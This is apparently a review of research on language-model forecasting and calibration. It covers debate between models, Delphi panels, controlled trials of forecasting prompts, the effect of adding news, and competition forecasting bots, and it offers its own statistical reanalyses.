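Vamosi and Forkert studied open discussion between two reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion parameters. The models answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model gave an answer and a confidence, and the other looked for flaws and gave its own answer. The discussion ended if they agreed, and otherwise each had up to one more turn.

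Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 finished above Qwen3's starting accuracy, so it must have done more than adopt Qwen3's first answers. The experiment did not include a baseline that combines the two models' independent answers, for example by taking the more confident one.

Before discussion, the models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Discussion then raised their confidence. A second speaker who agreed with the first was usually very confident, even if the first had been unsure. Models that changed their answer often became more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old one, and models that defended their answer lost no confidence under criticism. The first speaker was instructed to be confident, which may have inflated these figures. The paper does not report ECE or AUROC.

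Models were also more likely to give way to a more confident opponent. If confidence hardly differs between right and wrong answers, they are being swayed by something nearly unrelated to correctness. Discussion still corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence, which suggests that the arguments themselves had an effect.

### How much agreement should count

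Some increase in confidence after agreement is reasonable, because two models are less likely to be wrong together than one is alone. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, worked out how large the increase should be. If the models' errors are independent, the formula is the one Kumaran and colleagues used as their benchmark for advice, with the second model's confidence in place of the adviser's accuracy. By this formula, if two models give the same answer with 80% and 70% confidence, their combined confidence should be about 90%.

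Models that have read each other's reasoning do not make independent errors, so the formula counts some evidence twice. Elahi and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount fitted to labelled examples. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. At that value, the combined confidence of the two agreeing models in the example falls from 90% to 81%, barely above the first model's 80%. For written confidence, the discount cut average ECE from 0.112 to 0.063 and left the ranking of answers almost unchanged.

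In the full method, each model keeps its initial answer unless discussion has raised its confidence by more than a learned threshold, and the formula then combines the two models' resulting answers. Elahi and colleagues compared this with ordinary discussion, in which each model reads the other's reasoning once and answers again, and with discussion only when the first answers differ. They tested 30 pairs of open models on five tasks. The table shows Brier scores for written confidence.

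| Task | Best single model | Discussion | Discussion only after disagreement | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.149 | 0.169 | 0.139 | 0.133 |
| Identifying an author's stance (VAST) | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.206 | 0.198 |
| Identifying an author's stance (EZStance) | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.224 |
| Detecting hate speech (HatEval) | 0.241 | 0.246 | 0.241 | 0.234 |
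| College-level knowledge (MMLU) | 0.237 | 0.214 | 0.231 | 0.223 |

All of these scores were calculated after temperature scaling, fitted separately for each system, so a general lowering of confidence is unlikely to explain the differences. Ordinary discussion clearly helped only on MMLU, and it made the probabilities noticeably worse on BoolQ. Changes in accuracy explain much of this pattern. Accuracy rose by 4 points on MMLU and fell by 3 to 8 points on the other four tasks.

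Combining the confidences improved the Brier score on every task. To measure discrimination, Elahi and colleagues discarded the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the rest. This average also rises when a system gets more answers right, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. On BoolQ and VAST, it rose by nearly 8 points while accuracy changed by less than 1 point, which is good evidence of better discrimination. On HatEval, it rose by 1.4 points and accuracy rose by 3.4, so higher accuracy could account for the whole gain.

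The method did substantially worse when it skipped the discussion and combined only the initial answers. This is some of the best evidence that exchanging arguments helps more than pooling answers alone. However, the full method can draw on four answers, two from before the discussion and two from after, while the version without discussion has only two. Giving that version two extra independent answers would show how much of the gain comes from the exchange. The method also needs labelled examples to set its thresholds, so a prompt alone can't reproduce it.

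### Showing each other's confidence

Sharing confidence figures in a discussion can show a model that the other is more reliable on the subject. Lin and Hooi had GPT-4o-mini discuss questions with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. Each model gave a reason, an answer and a confidence, then did so again in two further rounds. In one version, Lin and Hooi corrected each confidence with Platt scaling before passing it to the other model. The table shows the accuracy of the final answer.

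| Partner and questions | No confidence shown | Raw confidence | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, long arithmetic (BIGGSM) | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama, mixed reasoning (BBH) | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama, academic knowledge (MMLU) | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| Llama, competition mathematics (MATH) | 69.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Phi-4, BIGGSM | 69.3% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4, BBH | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
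| Phi-4, MMLU | 80.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Phi-4, MATH | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

Showing confidence helped in nearly every case, and recalibrating it usually added less. Part of the gain comes from how the system settled disagreements. It picked the more confident model's answer when it had confidence figures, and otherwise picked one of the two answers at random. But each model's own final answers also improved in all 16 comparisons of recalibrated confidence with no confidence figures, so the figures must have influenced the discussion too.

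Discussion did not always improve accuracy. Phi-4 alone answered 76.0% of the arithmetic problems correctly, a higher share than in any of its discussions with GPT-4o-mini.

Lin and Hooi don't report ECE, but they do report how often the right model was more confident when the two models disagreed, with confidence computed from token probabilities. On MMLU with Phi-4, the right model had the higher recalibrated confidence in 67% of disagreements before the discussion and in 57% of those that remained after one round. Without recalibration, the figure fell from 61% to 27%, so the wrong model was usually more confident after the round. The figure also fell in the other four settings they report.

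Discussion may not have made the models' confidence less reliable. The easier disagreements may have ended in the first round, leaving the cases in which a wrong model was especially confident. Either way, when two models still disagree after a discussion, the more confident one is not much more likely to be right, and it may be less likely if confidence is measured by raw token probabilities.

### Why copies of one model gain little

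*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared discussion with a simple vote. Five copies of a small model answered each question, then read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. A majority vote on the original answers beat a vote after the discussion in nine of 12 comparisons across two models and six question sets. On grade-school mathematics, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.8% with the first vote and 84.7% after the discussion.

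They explain this with a model of debate by Choi and colleagues. In the model, each copy keeps a tally of support for every possible answer and picks answers in proportion to it. When it reads the group's answers, it adds one count for each. A copy with six of its ten counts on the right answer picks it 60% of the time. If the other four copies have the same tally, the five answers include three right ones on average, which brings the tally to nine out of 15, still 60%. The expected chance of a right answer therefore never changes, a property that makes the process a martingale.

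In this model, the average stays at 60%, but each discussion drifts up or down as early answers attract more support. The copies end up agreeing more often without becoming more accurate. Anyone who uses their final agreement as a measure of confidence will therefore overestimate how likely they are to be right.

This picture is simplified because counting answers leaves out the arguments, in which one copy may point out a mistake in another's calculation. But the voting results suggest that such corrections were too rare, or too often cancelled out by wrong ones, to make the discussion worthwhile.

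Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to sample ten answers and start the discussion from five chosen to be as varied as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was correct from 79% to 91%. The discussion then beat the ordinary majority vote in eight of 12 comparisons, but it drew on ten sampled answers while the vote used only five. Choosing for variety also discards the number of copies that gave each answer, which is a useful measure of confidence.

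The second remedy was to train the copies to state their confidence accurately and to take account of one another's. In the tally model, this amounts to giving confident answers more weight. Zhu and colleagues prove that the group then improves on average if confident answers are right more often than unconfident ones. If every answer has the same confidence, the weights are equal and the advantage disappears. Confidence therefore helps a group by discriminating between right and wrong answers, and a prompt that lowers every confidence figure equally would not help.

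The fairest test of this idea compares the trained copies with others that were similarly trained to choose an answer but weren't rewarded for accurate confidence. When both started from the same varied answers, the copies rewarded for accurate confidence did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, often by only a point or two. All of these results concern accuracy, and the paper doesn't report whether the stated confidence became better calibrated.

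### Anonymous rounds of revision

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran a Delphi panel of five copies of one language model, each playing a different expert role, such as malware analyst or security compliance officer. Each copy gave an estimate and its reasons. A language model acting as mediator summarised the arguments without attributing them, and the panel then revised its estimates.

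In the paper's calibration test, panels estimated how often a particular AI agent would succeed at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the success rates of other agents. ECE was low for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. The test used a single round with no summary or revision, so these results support averaging five estimates but don't show whether discussion helps. Estimating a success rate from similar ones is also a different task from predicting whether one particular event will happen.

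When Lorenz and Fritz used a second round, its clearest effect was to bring the panel's estimates closer together. In a repeat of a human study on ransomware, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 in the second. Estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 in the second. Each panel used a single model, and no model was shown another's arguments.

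The panel would seem to have become much more certain if judged by its final spread, although it had received no new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models instead. Individual panellists' ranges in the cybersecurity tests were also too narrow to use as confidence intervals, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

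One question in the ransomware study shows how a panel of copies can share a mistake. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question asked for the amount paid, but four of the five members of each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. They did not correct the misunderstanding when they revised their estimates. With a clearer question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human experts' median.

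### Discussion between forecasters

Averaging forecasts works well even when the forecasters never communicate. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites an experiment in which the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as the forecast of a human crowd. The question is whether discussion between models can improve on such a median.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested this on 202 questions from a forecasting tournament run by the website Metaculus. In groups of three, models forecast each event separately, then read one another's forecasts and reasons and revised their own. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of one of these models. In some tests all three had the same background information, and in others each had a third of it. The table shows the Brier score of each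 group's median forecast.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Copies | Shared | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.12 |
| Copies | Divided | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.90 |

Discussion helped groups of different models by 0.008 or 0.009 but did not help groups of copies, as the martingale argument predicts. Averaging alone can't produce the improvement, because the comparison is between two medians. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies make correlated errors, so a copy's forecast doesn't add an independent view.

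The evidence is thin. Only one of the four results is significant, and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for testing four groups. But with shared information, the difference between groups of different models and groups of copies is larger than either change, at between two and three standard errors by a rough calculation from the paper's figures.

The table also shows that the median of three different models was better than the median of three copies even before any discussion, by 0.009 with shared information and 0.016 with divided information. Using different models therefore improved the forecasts at least as much as discussion did, without requiring a second round.

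The calibration curves showed no consistent change after discussion, though with only 202 questions they are noisy. If the improvement for different models is real, it may have come from better discrimination, which the paper doesn't measure separately.

Schneider and Schramm expected discussion to help most when each model held different information, because the models could pool what they knew. They couldn't test this properly because the background information itself didn't improve the forecasts. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue that designers of multi-model systems have neglected the choice of which information each model receives. In a related approach, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) combine several models with document search and explicit arguments in *Retrieval and Argumentation Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*.

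Cost makes these designs hard to compare. A second round at least doubles the number of model calls, and the same budget could instead pay for more independent forecasts or another model. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cite an audit in which none of eight papers on AI agents reported the agents' running costs.

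## Controlled trials of prompts on forecasting questions

In the largest controlled trial of forecasting prompts, Schoenegger and colleagues put the same 100 questions to the same four models under 38 prompts, changing only the instruction and using no discussion or search. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis that favoured a particular prompt.

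### Adding one instruction at a time

The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and they all resolved in December 2024. One asked whether Ukraine would regain control over Crimea before the end of the year. Another asked whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on 15 December than a week earlier. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all with training data ending in July 2024 or earlier.

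The control prompt requested only a percentage, and each of the other 37 added an instruction or reworded the request. The premortem prompt told the model to imagine that a year had passed and the event had definitely happened, then that it had definitely not happened, and to explain both outcomes. This was milder than the name suggests, and closer to listing pros and cons than to imagining failure. The one-year horizon didn't fit questions that would resolve within weeks.

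For each question and model, the researchers subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from the other prompt's score, so a negative number is an improvement. The table shows the results of their main analysis and a simpler test, and the average distance of the forecasts from 50%.

| Prompt | Brier change, main analysis | Brier change, simpler test | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
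| Control | – | – | 13.4 |
| Frequency in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 | 15.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | −0.016 | 17.2 |
| Step-back (name a guiding principle) | −0.011 | −0.015 | 15.1 |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | −0.013 | 15.4 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | −0.009 | 16.5 |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 | −0.008 | 13.9 |
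| Warning against overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 | 13.7 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | +0.028 | 17.5 |

Only the last two effects were significant in the main analysis, and both were harmful. With the Bayesian prompt, the model had to start from a prior probability and update it after each new piece of information. With the other, it had to propose five answers, weigh the strengths and weaknesses of each, and select the most promising.

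### Why three prompts passed the simpler test

In the simpler test, the frequency, base-rate and step-back prompts also beat the control by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of prompts. That test treats the roughly 390 forecasts per prompt as independent, although they come from 100 questions put to four models. The main analysis accounts for differences between questions and models.

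This is the usual reason to prefer the main analysis, but it doesn't explain the different results here. For the base-rate prompt, the standard error was about 0.005 in both tests. The results differed because the estimates for nearly every prompt were about 0.005 more favourable in the simpler test. The 37 estimates in the main analysis add up to almost exactly zero, which suggests that the analysis compared each prompt with the average prompt, although the paper describes it as a comparison with the control.

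If so, both results make sense. The base-rate prompt beat the control by 0.016 and the average prompt by 0.011. In the simpler test, telling the model to repeat the question improved on the control by 0.011, and telling it to take a deep breath did so by 0.009. Some of the apparent benefit of the base-rate prompt may therefore come from adding almost any instruction, or from bad luck in the control forecasts, which every comparison shares.

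The paper also seems to have corrected the p-values in its main analysis twice. With a single correction, they would be 0.13 for the frequency prompt and 0.25 for the base-rate prompt, so neither result would become significant.

The 95% interval for the base-rate prompt runs from about −0.021 to −0.001 before correction for multiple comparisons. A hundred questions are too few to establish a gain of 0.01, so a null result in a trial of this size doesn't rule out a useful effect.

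### Moving away from 50% in the right direction

The Bayesian prompt moved forecasts furthest from 50%, which suggests that it made the models too extreme. But step-by-step reasoning also moved them well away from 50%, and its Brier score was better than the control's. Rewriting the Brier score explains the difference. Let d be the forecast minus 0.5, and let e be the outcome minus 0.5, so that e is +0.5 if the event happens and −0.5 if it doesn't. Then

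Brier = 0.25 + mean of d² − 2 × mean of (d × e)

The first term is the score for always saying 50%. The second is the penalty for moving away from 50% in either direction. The last is the benefit of moving in the right direction. The published means and standard deviations, together with the Brier changes from the simpler test, are enough to estimate how each prompt changed the penalty and the benefit.

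| Prompt | Added cost of distance | Added benefit of direction | Net Brier change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.017 | 0.033 | −0.016 |
| Base rate first | 0.012 | 0.028 | −0.016 |
| Pros and cons | 0.003 | 0.017 | −0.014 |
| Premortem | 0.003 | 0.016 | −0.013 |
| Self-critique | 0.018 | 0.027 | −0.009 |
| Warning against overconfidence | −0.002 | 0.002 | −0.004 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.027 | 0.002 | +0.025 |
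| Propose, evaluate, select | 0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |

Step-by-step reasoning improved forecasts about twice as much through direction as it worsened them through distance. The Bayesian prompt made forecasts more extreme with almost no gain in direction. Selecting among five answers also made forecasts more extreme, and it worsened their direction.

The same arithmetic allows a rough recalibration test. The published averages imply a Brier score of about 0.22 for the control. Its forecasts would have scored best if they had all been moved about a tenth of the way towards 50%, so there was little overconfidence for a prompt to correct. The Bayesian forecasts needed to move almost half of the way. Even then their score would have been about 0.23, still worse than the control's, so overconfidence explains only part of the harm.

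A prompt can move forecasts in the right direction by correcting a general lean towards "yes", without improving discrimination. The five prompts with the highest average forecasts all scored worse than the average prompt, and the six with the lowest all scored better. If 35% of the events happened, lowering every control forecast by 2.5 percentage points (the difference between the control's average and the base-rate prompt's) would improve the Brier score by a little under 0.005, which is over a quarter of the base-rate prompt's advantage over the control.

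### How the two harmful prompts may have worked

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the probabilistic reasoning behind it. Such a model could count the same evidence more than once. Suppose it starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and considers three news reports that each double the odds. If the reports are independent, the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. If all three repeat one announcement, the odds should double only once, which gives 33%. A prompt that requires an update for each new piece of information makes this mistake easy to make. Elahi and colleagues had to discount combined confidence for the same reason.

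The other harmful prompt loses the benefit of averaging candidate forecasts, however well the model reasons. For any set of forecasts on the same question, the average Brier score equals the score of their mean plus their variance. If the candidates are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, picking one at random scores 0.02 worse on average than forecasting their mean of 40%. Selection therefore beats averaging only if the model can tell which candidates are better, and the results suggest it couldn't. A prompt that had the model produce three answers and choose the most consistent one also scored slightly worse than the control, though not significantly.

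These explanations are conjectures, since the trial compared only the final forecasts. The trial also tested only one wording of each prompt, and a Bayesian prompt that told the model to check for overlapping evidence might do better.

### Combined prompts and conditional odds

In a second study, the researchers reused the 100 questions to test 18 longer prompts. They made some by combining the more promising instructions from the first study, generated some with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and took others from earlier forecasting research. They also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini.

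Combining instructions did not produce the sum of their separate gains. The base-rate and step-by-step prompts had each beaten the control by 0.016 in the simpler test, but together they beat it by only 0.007. A prompt containing all the successful instructions from research on human judgment did best, beating the control by 0.017, but no improvement was statistically significant after correction. Since the researchers had picked the instructions for their good results, some decline was likely even with the same questions. Including the reasoning models barely changed the findings.

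Only one prompt had a significant effect in the main analysis, and it raised the Brier score by 0.023. A superforecaster (an experienced forecaster with an outstanding record) wrote it for ForecastBench. The model gave initial odds for the event, then named two or three related statements that would make the event more or less likely if true. It estimated the odds of the event given each statement, and then gave overall odds.

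The trouble may be that the prompt covers only part of the necessary calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company misses a debt payment. It has a 60% chance of going bankrupt if it does and a 3% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of bankruptcy is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 3% ≈ 6%

The prompt elicits the 60% but not the 5% or the 3%. A model that gives too much weight to such conditional estimates will forecast too high. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while the models' averages over all prompts ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%. Koehler's account of human judgment predicts the same error, because assuming that something is true makes it seem more likely. The last step may also have caused errors, since it called for an odds ratio but required the answer as a percentage, and odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20%, not 25%.

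The evidence of harm is weaker here than for the Bayesian prompt. In the simpler test, the increase was 0.016 and did not remain significant after correction.

### Trials on newer models

No published trial appears to have repeated the 38-prompt comparison on models from 2026, with or without search. The results may not carry over, because newer models can start from very different forecasts. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested four recent models on whether Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini tended to give probabilities that were too low, but their Brier scores of 0.101 to 0.130 were still much better than the 0.193 from forecasting the base rate. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223.

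A prompt that moved forecasts towards 50% would have much more to correct in DeepSeek than in the 2024 models. But Platt scaling already brought DeepSeek's score down to 0.148, so a prompt would have to beat that to be worth using. Random variation is also a bigger problem with such a model. In a smaller sample, DeepSeek's forecast switched between 0% and 100% on about a fifth of the trials when it was asked the same question again, so comparing prompts on one run each could easily mislead.

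Some later studies tested individual instructions without search:

| Study | Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* | Consider similar studies, or a mixture of scenarios | No systematic gain |
| *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) | State that the base rate is 50% | Some improvement |
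| *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) | Predict a football score before or after the probabilities | Brier difference of −0.0008 |
| *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) | Replace a detailed prompt with a simpler one | Score fell from 70.6 to 65.3 (higher is better) |

Vivalt had recent models, up to GPT-6 Astra, predict the results of economics experiments from the researchers' published plans. This is the closest later test of a base-rate prompt, but the models forecast effect sizes, so the result is only indirect evidence about probability forecasts.

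The second study supplied a base rate instead of asking the models to recall one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had been giving probabilities that were too low on average and scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Telling them the true rate helped correct this bias. Training models to score well helped far more and also improved discrimination.

The football result is a more informative null result than most in the 38-prompt trial, because its 95% interval (−0.0044 to 0.0029) rules out even a small effect on the Brier score. The 5.3-point drop in the last row is much larger and is a reason not to dismiss prompts altogether. However, the two prompts differed throughout, so that result doesn't show which instruction mattered.

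More elaborate methods can also harm calibration. *SocietyBench* (2026) tested three frameworks that had a model plan or debate before forecasting social events, and none helped. Calibration worsened the most, by as much as 5.8 points on the benchmark's scale, while forecasts of when events would happen barely changed.

A prompt's effect is harder to determine when the model can search. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasting agents, tells the agent to run several searches, check sources against one another and make a case against the likely answer. In one trial, the agent answered without searching. An experiment on such a prompt therefore needs to check whether the model followed the instructions as well as how accurate its forecasts were.

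### Naming the scoring rule

One of the 38 prompts explained that a Brier score would measure the forecast's accuracy. It had no significant effect (+0.006). Another offered a tip for extreme forecasts, from $100 at 0% or 100% down to nothing at 50%. The models' forecasts did become more extreme, averaging 16.0 points from 50% compared with 13.4 for the control, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

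*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar instructions on medical probabilities. The models read a short description of a patient and estimated the chance that the patient had, for example, heart disease or diabetes. Some prompts named a scoring rule (squared error or absolute error), and another called for "proper Bayesian reasoning". The table shows the typical change from the plain prompt, in percentage points, averaged over four medical datasets. The first column shows how much answers varied when the researchers repeated the plain prompt.

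| Model | Repeating the plain prompt | Squared error | Absolute error | Bayesian reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

The two scoring rules should have opposite effects on a forecaster who cares only about the score. Squared error rewards stating one's true belief, but absolute error rewards exaggeration. If a doctor believes that a patient has a 70% chance of being ill, stating a probability p has an expected absolute error of

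0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p

This is smallest at p = 1, so the best answer is 100%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 evidently did not exaggerate like this, because their answers changed about as little under absolute error as under squared error. Llama's answers changed a lot, but by the same amount under both rules, which suggests it reacted to the extra text and not to the difference between the rules. The prompts also told the models to give their best estimate, which may have discouraged exaggeration.

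In every model, the Bayesian instruction moved probabilities more than either scoring rule did, and in the 38-prompt trial it had also moved forecasts furthest from 50%. But Yamin and colleagues measured only how far the probabilities moved, not whether they became more accurate. A prior is also easier to find in medicine, where a model may know how common a disease is, than for a one-off political event.

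A scoring rule has more influence when developers use it in training than when a prompt only names it, because training changes the model in response to each forecast's score and the prompt gives no such feedback. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained with different rules. Training on the Brier score mainly made forecasts more informative about which events would happen, while another rule did most to reduce overall bias.

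### Asking for the crux

Forecasters often look for a question's cruxes, the uncertain facts that would change their conclusion. A prompt could ask a model to list these before it gives a probability, in the hope that it will then weigh them properly. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name their cruxes in advance.

The researchers used 15 events from Metaculus and 59 college basketball games. Models forecast each one many times, and the forecasts were compared in pairs to find the factual questions on which they disagreed, called cruxes. The researchers then counted how often these cruxes matched the ones a model had predicted before seeing any forecast. To account for chance matches, they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and counted again.

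The predicted cruxes matched the actual disagreements less often than the shuffled ones did. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was that free throws might be decisive, but the forecasts differed over things like how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better, but typically missed many of the cruxes found by comparing several forecasts.

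The basketball games are the fairer test because the same model predicted the cruxes and wrote the forecasts, using the same scouting reports. On the Metaculus events, the forecasting model searched the web, but the model predicting the cruxes was given only the question, so it lacked some of the evidence.

The study measures whether a model can anticipate its own disagreements, not whether its forecasts are accurate or calibrated. A fact can also be important without being a crux in this sense. If every forecast of an airline's bankruptcy assumes the company is short of cash, its cash position won't appear among the disagreements, though it may largely determine the outcome. CruxBench, a benchmark cited by Reber and colleagues, tests importance more directly by measuring how far the answer to a named crux moves a prediction market. Its best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for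 choosing the moment at random.

These results give little reason to expect a crux prompt to improve probabilities, but they don't rule it out. The closest prompt tested, in the 38-prompt trial, had models list missing data, possible flaws in their reasoning and unexpected events. It improved the Brier score by 0.005, which was not significant.

### Adding news to the same prompt

If instructions change forecasts only slightly, new evidence might change them more. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions, both without news and with up to ten news extracts published before the question was created.

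Both versions used nearly the same deliberation prompt. The model listed reasons for "no" and "yes", rated their strength, gave an initial probability, and checked whether it was overconfident or underconfident. Schoenegger and colleagues tested almost the same prompt in their second study and found no significant effect (+0.004).

The table shows the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, averaged over the four models.

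| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall, GPT-5 got five more questions right with news, while the other three models each got three to six fewer. Each category had 25 questions, so much of the variation could be chance, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

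The paper's Brier scores and ECE are less reliable than these percentages. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions right without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. A forecaster on the right side of 50% that often can't score above 0.34. The likely cause is that the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, while the scoring formula treated the confidence as the probability of "yes". A "no" with 85% confidence would then be scored as an 85% chance of "yes". In the published examples, one "no" comes with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85, so the models seem to have used the number sometimes as the probability of "yes" and sometimes as confidence in their answer.

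The examples also show how news can mislead a model that has just considered both sides. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. A model first said "no" with high confidence, citing precedent and political obstacles, but changed to "yes", the wrong answer, after reading headlines that such tariffs were likely. Another question asked whether applications to a programme called MATS would open in March. Without news, the model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. The news search returned mostly articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model changed both its interpretation and its answer.

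In both cases, the prompt asked for reasons on each side and a check for overconfidence, but neither step corrected the mistake. In the MATS example, the model weighed arguments about the wrong event, so an instruction to verify what the question referred to would have helped more than another request for counterarguments.

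## Forecasting systems in use

People who enter language models in forecasting competitions rarely rely on a prompt alone. A typical competition bot searches the news, writes out its reasoning, and averages several runs, and some developers then correct the average statistically. A bot's score reflects all of these steps. To find out what the deliberation contributes, researchers need ablations, in which they remove one part of the system and measure how much the score drops.

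### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs a bot tournament called FutureEval and has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

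Four of the ten professional forecasters outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so adding more forecasts to an average does not help if they are poor.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. However, many ForecastBench entrants see the market price before they forecast. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it.

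The leading systems usually come from specialised companies, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them. If so, the specialists' additions, including search, averaging, training and prompts, together improve forecasts by about as much as six months of general progress, and the share due to prompts is unknown.

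### The instructions in two systems

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF). The model reads the question, estimates a base rate, and then enters a loop of up to ten steps. At each step it makes one search or other tool call and rewrites a short record of its beliefs. The record contains a probability, a confidence level, evidence for and against the event with sources, and questions still to investigate. The model must also explain why each new piece of evidence changed its probability. It submits a forecast between 5% and 95% once the probability settles, and the system averages the forecasts from five runs.

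One run, on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, shows how the record works. The model's forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% after the first search, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after the model found that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. Several more searches did not change the forecast. The model then found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which take years to update, and submitted 28%. The site did not make the change in time. The base rate was a sensible starting point, but the decisive step was finding the fact about the map images, which the other four runs missed.

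AlphaBet, the system in Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, runs in Forecast-Dojo, an environment from September 2026 that replays dated news so that an agent can search only what was available on the forecast date. Its instructions have six steps:

1. Read exactly what will settle the question, including the source and the deadline.
2. Set a base rate before considering any specifics, and anchor on it.
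3. Split the question into the few sub-questions that would most change the estimate, and research each.
4. Calculate whatever can be calculated, using code.
5. List the main drivers for and against each outcome, then ask "what would have to be true for this forecast to be wrong?"
6. Commit to precise probabilities, without giving 0 or 1 to anything that is merely unlikely or likely.

The fourth step includes a formula for turning a historical record into a forecast. If an event has happened k times in n years and t years remain, the chance of at least one more occurrence is 1 − e^(−kt/n). For example, an event that happened three times in 20 years has about a 7% chance of happening again in the remaining six months.

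This prompt combines several prompt families that researchers have tested separately, including base rates, reasons on both sides and a search for ways the forecast could be wrong. But the model does not record a probability before and after the fifth step, which asks how the forecast might be wrong, so the results can't show whether that step changes the forecast, or in which direction.

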